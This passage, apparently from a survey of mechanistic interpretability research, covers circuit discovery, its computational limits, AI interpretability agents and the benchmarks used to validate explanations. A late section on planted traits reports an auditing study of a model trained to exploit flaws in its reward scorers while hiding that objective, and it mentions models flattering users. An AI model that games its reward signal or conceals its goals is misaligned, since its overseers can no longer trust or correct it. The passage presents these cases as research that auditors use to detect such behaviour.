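It may not matter that several explanations fit. Physicists can describe the same motion in terms of forces or energy, and they use whichever is more convenient. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or steer a network may not care which of two explanations is right as long as both work. Wu, Geiger and colleagues made a similar argument in the dispute over patching directions, defending distributed alignment search partly because its results are useful for prediction and control.

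This attitude is reasonable when the explanations agree on everything that matters for the purpose. It is riskier when someone relies on an explanation in situations where nobody has compared it with its rivals. Suppose a company has to explain to a regulator how its model makes a certain decision. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven kinds of choices that analysts make and reports that equally defensible choices can produce different circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. The regulator could then receive a different account depending on who did the analysis, even if everyone had full access and made no mistakes.

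### What the explanations have in common

Researchers can also look for what all the valid explanations share. Both explanations of the XOR network imply that h₂ is active only when both inputs are 1 and that it cancels h₁'s contribution. We can rely on these two claims without deciding whether h₁ stands for OR or for a count.

It is unclear how much the explanations of larger models have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a hopeful result for Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers changed the inputs but kept the task the same, they found circuits with different parts that did the same thing and could replace one another. If this is typical, researchers could report the shared function without worrying much about the exact parts. But *Explanation Multiplicity* found the opposite when the analysts' choices varied. The two results are compatible,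 since changing the inputs is different from changing the analysis, but they suggest that researchers can't assume two circuits are interchangeable without testing them.

Two teams may find different circuits for the same task and both be right. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually look for one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. But a model might retrieve a memorised answer for 2 + 2 and calculate 47 + 85, so teams using different examples would find different circuits. The paper proposes grouping the examples by which parts of the model they depend on, then looking for a circuit in each group. Disagreements of this kind arise because one network contains several mechanisms for the same behaviour, not because one mechanism has several explanations, so full access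 can resolve them.

Self-repair creates a similar complication, because a part that can take over after an ablation may belong in one circuit and not in another. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a direct test for alternative circuits in three families of language models. After finding a group of neurons that produces an answer, researchers can test every subset of the group to see whether a different selection also produces it. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Some of a model's answers may therefore have a nearly unique explanation while others have many equally good ones, and researchers have to check each case to find out which.

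## The cost of analysing large networks

Researchers can test every subset of a group of neurons only if the group is small. Full observability makes each experiment on a network exact and easy to run, but a large network allows far more experiments than anyone can run. A complete account of its parts might also be too long to read.

### How many experiments there are

Ten units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, so a computer that runs a network 1,000 times a second can ablate every subset in about a second. A hundred units have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Ablating them all would take about 4 × 10¹³ years even at a billion runs a second, which is roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe.

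Researchers rarely need to test every subset, and they can start with single units and small groups. The table shows how long testing these would take for one input at 1,000 runs a second. The larger network has 460,000 neurons, about as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

| What the researchers ablate | 10,000 units | 460,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Every single unit | 10 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Every pair | 14 hours | 3.4 years |
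| Every group of three | 5 years | 500,000 years |

Even ten thousand units form about 50 million pairs. With 1,000 computers, researchers could test every pair in the larger network in a little over a day, but testing every group of three would still take about 500 years. They would then have to repeat the tests for other inputs.

Researchers can avoid many of these runs by estimating the effect of an ablation:

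effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × gradient

The gradient is the change in the output per small change in a unit's activation, and a single backward pass computes it for every unit. Estimating the effect of ablation from gradients works well when units contribute independently, but it can fail when they are redundant. Suppose a score is the smaller of 1 and u + v, and units u and v are both 1. A small change in either unit leaves the score at 1, so both gradients are zero. The resulting estimate of zero is right for each unit alone, since ablating one of them changes nothing. Adding the two estimates also gives zero for the pair, but ablating both lowers the score from 1 to 0. Language models often have this kind of redundancy, as self-repair shows, so researchers can't rely on gradient estimates for groups of units.

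### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

It is difficult to design a search that finds the important groups without trying them all, as a small example shows. Suppose a layer has five active units, A to E, and five later units are each assigned one of the pairs AB, BC, CD, DE and EA. A later unit is active only if both units in its pair are active, and the network gives its answer if at least one later unit is active. We want to prevent that answer by ablating as few of the units A to E as possible.

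Suppose a network has five units, A to E, and gives its answer as long as at least one of the pairs AB, BC, CD, DE and EA is intact. Each unit belongs to two pairs, so ablating one or two units disables at most four pairs and doesn't affect the answer. Ablating A, C and D stops it, but ablating A, B and C does not, because DE still works. Only five of the ten possible groups of three stop the answer. With 100 units there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20, and ablating smaller groups may not reveal which ones to try.

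This is a version of a problem called vertex cover. Some methods are much faster than trying every group, but no known method is fast for every arrangement of pairs. The problem is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

*Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) argues that this kind of difficulty would remain even if scientists overcame the other obstacles to understanding a neural circuit. A neuroscientist with full access to a brain would therefore face it too.

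In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) analysed how hard it is to compute answers to many of the questions that interpretability researchers ask. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks with units arranged in layers. They call a circuit sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the rest of the network is ablated, either for a single input or for all inputs. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so finding one is only interesting if it must also be small.

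| What the researchers want to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The smallest sufficient circuit for one input | Intractable |
| The smallest sufficient circuit for all inputs | Intractable |
| The smallest set of units whose ablation changes the output | Intractable |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one unit it can't do without | Fast |
| Units that are active for one list of inputs and inactive for another | Fast |

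"Intractable" means that the time needed can grow explosively with the size of the network. Many of the hard questions stay hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are kept small. Accepting an answer with a fixed error, a proportional error or a small chance of being wrong often doesn't help either. But Adolfi and colleagues found that researchers can translate some of the hard questions into better-studied problems that have good practical methods.

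Researchers can answer the fourth question in the table quickly by repeatedly halving the search. They put the units in some order and ablate the first half. If the network still gives the same output, they also ablate half of the remaining units. Otherwise, they restore half of the ones they ablated. After about 19 tests on a network with 460,000 units, they have a circuit that works and a unit whose removal breaks it. Adolfi and colleagues call this circuit quasi-minimal. It may still contain thousands of units that do nothing, but someone who only wants to stop a behaviour may only need to find the one unit that breaks the circuit.

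### What worst-case proofs imply for trained networks

These results concern the worst case. The proofs show that one can build networks in which finding the smallest circuit amounts to solving a hard puzzle, like the one with the five pairs, but training might seldom produce them. Other NP-hard problems, such as scheduling, are often manageable in practice because real cases have helpful structure.

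In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) gives an example of removing a system's inputs instead of its internal parts. The system classified images of digits divided into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its decisions on 510 test images, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations of values. Checking that a subset of inputs is enough for every combination is intractable in general, but this classifier was a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of simple tests. Simas could therefore compare the tree's final branches instead of running every combination.

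Nobody has found comparable structure in a large language model, so we don't know whether its circuits are among the easy cases. If most computer scientists are right that no fast method solves every case of an NP-hard problem, the proofs rule out a fast method that finds the smallest circuit in every network. Researchers who use a fast method therefore need separate evidence that it worked on the network they are studying.

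### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show how a fast search can go wrong. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a network has two inputs, x and y, which are 0 or 1, and six parts that compute

y, x, x, x XOR y, x XOR y, 0

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of these parts are 1. The two copies of x cancel out, as do the two copies of x XOR y, so the output is y, which the first part alone would produce.

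A common search method goes through the parts once and removes each one that the circuit doesn't need. Starting from the end, it removes the sixth part, which is always 0. Removing the fifth would leave a single x XOR y with nothing to cancel it, making the output wrong, so the search keeps that part. Removing any of the other four would also make the output wrong. The search therefore ends with five parts, none of which can be removed alone, even though one part would be enough. To guarantee the smallest circuit, a search has to consider removing several parts together, and the number of groups to consider is again enormous.

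Researchers also usually test a circuit only on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead used a verifier, a program that proves what a network will do for every input in a range. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1) must lie between 0 and 0.2. The verifier calculates such limits layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases when they are too loose. They joined each network and its candidate circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then used the verifier to check that the two outputs could never differ by more than a set amount.

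They tested this on four small image networks. The parts they considered were neurons or filters, which are groups of units with shared weights:

| Task | Parts | Time without a guarantee | Circuits that held over the whole range | Time with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 0.3 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
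| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.1 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 0.2 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The fourth column refers to the circuits found by testing only sample images. Most of them stopped matching the network somewhere within a small range around those images. The guaranteed circuits always matched and were only slightly larger, averaging 19 filters instead of 16 for the photographs.

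But each guarantee covers only three images and small changes to them. In a separate test, Hadad and colleagues kept the images fixed and let the activations outside the circuit vary over a range, which took 90 minutes per circuit for the photographs. Verifiers can now handle image networks with millions of weights, but transformers remain a major challenge. A guarantee also shows only that the circuit behaves like the network, so someone still has to work out what the circuit does.

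### What a few hours of work yields

People who study commercial language models settle for much weaker evidence. In 2025, Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at its answer to a single prompt. The researchers train a second network to approximate the model's MLPs using interpretable features. They then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and discard the weakest connections to leave a diagram that a person can try to read.

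In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic estimated that their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic added in its announcement that analysing a prompt of only a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. If each prompt took three hours, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work and produce about 250 satisfying accounts. Even those accounts would leave out part of what the model does.

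Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, note that attribution graphs do not fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, and that the general connections between features are very noisy, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt to get clear results. Understanding one answer may therefore not save much work on the next, which makes scale a more serious problem. An earlier method for building circuits out of features needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour.

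### Compact proofs

Researchers can also measure how much an explanation helps by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did for the network that combines shuffles. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had already tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of several numbers, then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each. Without an explanation to shorten the proof, they would have to run a network on every possible input, and four numbers from 0 to 63 already give 64⁴, or about 17 million, inputs.

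Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways to construct such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate explanations led to tighter guarantees.

The main obstacle was the small errors left over after an explanation has captured the overall pattern. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 terms, each of which is either 0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 1 or −1. But a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 10 or −10, which may be enough to change the answer. In a deep network, these allowances build up from layer to layer. An explanation can therefore be nearly right everywhere and still not give a useful guarantee unless the proof also describes the errors, which makes it longer.

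### Does a short description exist?

Lillicrap and Kording argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) that a trained network may have no description short enough for a person to understand. A program that learns to recognise objects can be written in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights, which contain its knowledge of what many kinds of objects look like. They conclude that such a network is far easier to understand through the code that produced it than through its connections or the tuning of its units. They suspect that the same is true of brains, and that neuroscientists should therefore concentrate on learning and development.

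If a language model can recall a million unrelated facts, a description that lets us predict all its answers has to contain those facts. At one line per fact and 50 lines per page, it would fill 20,000 pages. Better concepts couldn't reduce this to a few paragraphs, because the facts don't follow from one another.

But an explanation of how a model retrieves facts doesn't have to list them, just as you can explain how a library's catalogue works without naming every book. The transformers that learned modular addition have thousands of weights, yet a formula with a few cosines describes most of what they do. Lillicrap and Kording are probably right that a complete description of a large network can't be short, but particular mechanisms may still have short descriptions. Even a small network, such as ARC's 432-weight one, doesn't always have a short explanation that people can find.

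For many purposes, a partial explanation is enough. Gao and colleagues suggest saving effort by studying only how a model handles an important kind of task, such as tasks involving deception. They also take seriously the possibility that capable models might perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which would limit what reverse-engineering can achieve.

### Training a network to be legible

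Interpretability researchers can also change the network they have to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was left. Each neuron then has few connections, so the model is less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did well when everything else was fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

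The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. In Python, a string that starts with a double quote must end with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit works as follows:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quote.
2. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal from there.
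4. The sign of the copied signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and predicts two brackets if the average is high enough. The model should therefore wrongly predict one bracket when a nested list is long. For example, if the threshold is 0.15, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is high enough, but the same brackets among 40 tokens give only 0.05. The explanation is partial and covers a very small part of one model, but it correctly predicted a mistake that both this model and ordinary models of similar ability made on long lists.

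Gao and colleagues studied only three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time to understand. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both for training and for use. If the total number of weights stays the same, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

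They therefore also trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one, using extra layers to translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other type of quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These are preliminary results with a four-layer model, but they suggest how a legible network might help explain an ordinary one.

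However, small circuits may be misleading. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. This can happen because the search rewards any set of nodes that does the task once the rest are frozen, even if the intact model does it differently. Gao and colleagues showed that ablating a circuit severely harms performance, so its nodes matter, but they accept that their tests of whether circuits match the model are imperfect.

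Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights on all kinds of text, so they didn't have to choose a task. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. For example, one weight mattered when the current token was "import" or "from".

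To test a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere, then restored it only where the rule applied. Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of only 0.0002. The rule then accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should make little difference. A weight counted as interpretable if its best rule accounted for at least 75% of the effect and the places outside the rule accounted for at most 25%. The rule also could apply to at most half of all tokens.

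| Model | Interpretable on the text used to write the rules | Reliably interpretable on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model from Drori | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are zero. Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable rule. The true share may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens and not, for instance, to whether a word means a person. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a rule predicts when a weight matters without explaining what the weight computes. The share also dropped on new text, and a study that skipped this test would have called about one in eight weights in the ordinary models interpretable.

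Researchers can sometimes train a smaller neural network to do the same task. Neuroscientists can choose a simpler animal, but they can't raise a mouse whose brain does the same things with a thousandth of the connections.

### Handing the analysis to AI systems

Even if every part has a short explanation, there may be too many parts for people to study. At one hour per neuron, one person working full-time would need well over 200 years to examine the 460,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers are therefore trying to hand the work to AI agents, which can write code, run experiments on a network and revise their hypotheses.

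*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 84 small transformers with known mechanisms. An earlier project had built these from short programs and retrained them so that their weights looked more natural. The agents received the correct circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, and had to work out what each part did. They observed a part, proposed a role for it, and tested that proposal by changing the part's activations. If the test failed, they tried again.

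The best agent assigned 79% of the parts to the right one of five general roles, and the agent that was best at describing whole tasks got 83% of the tasks right. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the circuits average fewer than two parts and one role, converting one value into another, covers 72 of the 163 parts. An agent that always chose that role would score 44%. Describing the parts in detail was harder, and no agent scored above 0.59 out of 1, with half a point for a partly correct description.

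The stronger agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude correctly explained eight of ten parts of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Newer models would probably do better, particularly at writing code.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with those published by human experts. The agent ran about 14 experiments or other tool calls for each part of a circuit, and its explanations looked competitive with the experts'. But a model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked to answer in a single step did about as well, so the agent's freedom to choose its own experiments seems to have added little. The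 underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, also showed signs of having memorised the published answer to at least one task, and could guess others from superficial clues.

Some of the human answers were doubtful too. Experts had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The agent had lost points for disagreeing with the experts about such heads, even where its own account was more accurate.

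This remedy also depends on full access. The agent in the study by Haklay and colleagues made 6,382 tool calls in total. If experiments and analysis both take little effort, it could be practical to study far more of a network than people could by themselves.

However, both studies gave the agents a circuit that others had already found, and the agents described its parts in terms of attention heads and MLPs, units that people had chosen. The studies therefore tested only the last stage of the work. Gao and colleagues suspect that a lack of good basic units for expressing a model's computations is holding back automated interpretability. If so, faster agents will help most once people, or perhaps other agents, have found a better way to divide up the network.

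## Checking an explanation when the right answer is unknown

Haklay and colleagues graded their AI agent against explanations by human experts. Some of those explanations turned out to be doubtful, but the researchers had nothing better to compare against. Jonas and Kording could check their results against the known design of the 6502 microprocessor, but nobody designed the circuits in a trained network, so no diagram of them exists.

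Full access settles many questions. If researchers estimate the effect of patching a head, they can check the estimate by actually patching it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses exact patching to grade fast estimates. On a task in which GPT-2 compares numbers, a common estimate identified 70% of the five most important heads on average, and a more careful one identified 83%. But no such measurement shows whether a head "signals which name to avoid", because that is a claim about what the head's activity stands for. Researchers can only test what follows from the claim.

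### Good scores for random networks

Researchers can check how much a good score means by applying the same method to a network with random weights, which contains no learned mechanism. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights.

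They then had a language model write a description of each feature from texts that activated it. Next, the language model read passages with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model and differed more in the smallest. In many cases, the autoencoders also approximated the activations of both versions about equally well.

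A random layer can preserve a lot of structure. Take the network that stores three features in two units, and add a layer with arbitrary weights:

- new unit 1 = 2 × unit 1 − unit 2
- new unit 2 = unit 1 + unit 2

| Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Korean text | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Academic citation | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−1.87, 0.37) |
| Web request | (−0.5, −0.87) | (−0.13, −1.37) |

The three features still have three different directions, so a sparse autoencoder could find a "Korean text" feature after a layer that has learned nothing about Korean. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason for their results. They also suggest that random networks may make their inputs look sparser than they are. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random representation, so that the network had nothing consistent to preserve, the descriptions did no better than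 chance.

Heap and colleagues say that some of the features sparse autoencoders find in trained models clearly reflect learned computation, though the average scores don't show this. Another measure did distinguish trained models from random ones. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to an increasingly wide variety of tokens, while features of the random models mostly responded to only one token or a few.

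*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data for which the right features were known. Each data point was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 active features from a set of 3,200. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Four popular types of autoencoder each captured about 71% of the variation in the data, but three found only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth found 43%. An autoencoder can therefore approximate activations fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

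They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of their parts at or near random values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation captured | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one attribute without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

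The partly random autoencoders were restricted to different degrees, however. In the mildest version, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37° from its random starting point. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, so these autoencoders may have learned quite a lot. The results support the conclusion that the measures are too lenient more strongly than the conclusion that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

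### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity was significantly related to the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Among 10,000 places, about 500 will pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

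*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, and that a correction for the number of tests often won't solve it. A method may find something in a random network that is much too strong to be a coincidence, because even random networks preserve information about their inputs. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a null model, such as the same design with random weights. If we analyse many random networks in the same way, we can calculate

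p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + all random networks).

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

The paper tried this on probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but they didn't do significantly better in any layer than probes trained on 100 random versions of BERT. A random network presumably preserves enough information about the words in a review for a probe to learn by itself that "terrible" suggests a negative review.

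Another test was more encouraging. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. Before the first layer, the word representations alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. By the end of the network, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography. Comparing them only with guessing would have overstated how much, because some of the information was already in the word representations.

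As this example shows, the choice of null model determines what is being tested. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the trained word representations and randomising the rest tests whether the layers add anything. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained version of the network. Neuroscientists can shuffle labels too, but they can't grow a brain with the same anatomy and random connection strengths.

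The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. The test rules out findings that would have appeared anyway, but two incompatible explanations can both pass. For example, "OR but not AND" and "count minus twice the carry" both fit the XOR network far better than they would fit most random networks.

### Programs compiled into weights

Another option is to build a network whose workings are known from the start. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the network works as follows:

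1. An MLP marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

If an interpretability method fails to find these two steps, we know that it has made a mistake.

However, compiled networks are far tidier than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own space in the running total, so there is no superposition. A method that works on them might fail when features overlap. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe passing such tests as a minimum requirement.

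The researchers tried to make the networks more realistic by training them to compress the running total into fewer numbers. The network that counts "x"s could work with six instead of 14. But a network that sorts numbers changed its method slightly. The original program represents each number's target position as a category, with a separate slot for each position, and the compressed network seems to have switched to a single number that grows with the position. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the program no longer described exactly how it worked, so it was no longer a reliable answer key for checking explanations of the network.

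### Networks trained to contain a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found a way to train a network without losing the answer key. They first decide which part of the new network should carry out each step of a program, then train it to meet three requirements:

- The network gives the right answers.
- Patching a part that carries out a step has the same effect as changing that step in the program.
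- Patching any other part has no effect.

Without the last requirement, the networks did the task correctly but also used parts outside the intended circuit. With it, Gupta and colleagues produced 86 small transformers, 85 based on short programs and one on a simplified version of the circuit for the task with Mary and John. They plotted the weights of one of these transformers, and the distribution was much like that of an ordinary trained network.

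The answer key still isn't perfect. When the researchers set parts outside the circuit to zero, the output sometimes changed. This can happen if, for example, a part's activation is always 3. Patching replaces 3 with 3 and has no effect, but setting the activation to zero removes a value that later parts rely on. Whether such a part belongs to the circuit depends on how one defines a circuit.

The networks are useful for comparing methods. Two ways of finding circuits had seemed about equally good when researchers compared them on networks that people had analysed by hand. On 16 networks from *InterpBench*, the method that tests connections by intervening on them clearly beat the one that learns which parts to keep. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) tested three other methods on the same collection and found that between 72% and 81% of their errors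 were true connections they missed. If this is also true of ordinary networks, published circuits may leave out true connections more often than they include false ones.

Producing many such networks is hard. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs, and only eight of the resulting networks passed its check. The paper also notes that no established method yields a provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

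### A shared benchmark

*MIB* compares methods mainly on ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks include choosing the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. There is no known correct circuit to compare with, so the benchmark measures how closely a circuit behaves like the full model when everything outside the circuit is patched. It uses the same faithfulness ratio as Arora and colleagues, in which 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

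Each method has to provide circuits of several sizes, which receive two overall scores. One rewards high faithfulness, and the other penalises any distance from 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 therefore does better than one with 0.8 on the first score but worse on the second. A faithfulness above 1 means that the circuit's output favours the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, which can happen if the circuit leaves out heads that normally make the right answer less likely.

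The best method therefore depends on what one wants. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that a competition based on the benchmark produced clear improvements but no overall winner. The method in *When Attribution Patching Lies* beat two standard ones on both scores in five of six settings. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares two newer methods, and one leads on the first score while the other leads on the second. Most of the lead on the first score comes from circuits with a faithfulness above 1, so the second score is probably better for someone who wants to know how the model actually behaves.

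The benchmark also tests whether researchers can locate a particular variable. For example, a model might add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 to the tens. If we replace this carry with the carry of 0 from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In Llama, the most successful baseline produced the expected answer in 65% of such tests at its best layer. The other tests may have failed because the method didn't find the carry properly, or because the model doesn't add by carrying. We can't tell which from the score unless we already know how the model adds.

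High scores can also be ambiguous. When researchers tried to isolate a city's country in Llama, swaps had the expected effect in 50% of cases with sparse autoencoder features, 53% with individual numbers from the running total and 58% with distributed alignment search, averaged over layers. A non-linear method from the competition reached 70%, but Arad and colleagues warn that it may have learned the variable rather than found it in the model. If so, a benchmark that rewards only the score would reward a less truthful explanation. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with random networks.

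### Whether results on built networks carry over

*MIB* includes one network, from the same line of work as *InterpBench*, that researchers trained to contain a known circuit for choosing the right name. GPT-2 Small does the same task, so we can check whether the same methods do well on both. In the first column of results, a method scores 1 if it ranks every true connection above every false one, and 0.5 is expected by chance. The second column measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so lower is better.

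| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate, with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Gradient estimate, with activations from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 Small but did worse than random choice on the network with the known circuit. The researchers ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may partly explain the difference. It also tests each connection separately, so it can miss redundant ones. The ranking of the two gradient estimates also reverses between the networks, though the GPT-2 score favours the second estimate because the benchmark also uses activations from another input.

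We can't tell from these numbers what went wrong. Perhaps the network with the known circuit is too different from an ordinary one. Or perhaps a circuit can imitate GPT-2 closely without containing the connections GPT-2 uses, in which case the second column is the misleading one.

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in their small networks won't work on the largest models either. This is plausible, but their training leaves the networks with very small gradients, so a method that relies on gradients could fail for this reason alone and still work on an ordinary network.

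Success on their networks is even weaker evidence, because each network performs a single task, while a language model performs a huge number with the same weights. People or language models wrote the programs, so the networks contain only mechanisms that someone could put into a short program. The pizza method for modular addition surprised the people who found it, and a collection of programs written in advance would probably not have included it.

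### Planted traits

Researchers can get closer to realistic conditions by giving a large language model a hidden trait through extra training and asking others to find it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find this hidden objective. Three succeeded. The fourth failed; it could only send the model messages and had no access to its weights or training data.

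This test is more useful for someone worried about dangerous models, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for and the model can do many other things. But the successful teams could also search the training data and talk to the model, so their success was not due to interpretability alone. To measure what interpretability adds, one would have to compare auditors with and without access to the model's internals, and give both groups the same other tools.

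The organisers know what they trained the model to do but not which mechanism the training produced, so they can check only part of an auditor's explanation. An auditor can correctly report that a model flatters its users but be wrong about what mechanism causes the flattery. A trait produced by a short period of extra training may also be easier to find than one that developed gradually along with the model's other abilities.

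### Writing a part by hand

Full access allows a stricter test. Researchers who think they know what part of a network computes can write new weights for that part from their explanation alone, swap them in and see whether the network still works. Lindner and colleagues suggest doing this with compiled programs, and gradually building a library of programs that can replace parts of trained networks.

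We can measure the result as

share recovered = (hand-written − ablated) ÷ (original − ablated).

Suppose a network is right 80% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 60% when we set the part to zero and rises to 78% when we use the hand-written version instead, so the hand-written version recovers 18 of the 20 points lost, or 90%. But if fixing the part at its average activation already gives 76%, only 4 points depend on the part responding to the input, and the hand-written version recovers 2 of them, or 50%.

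The new weights need to come from the explanation. If researchers instead train them until the network works again, the result shows only that some set of weights works, which they already knew. Copying the original weights would be equally uninformative.

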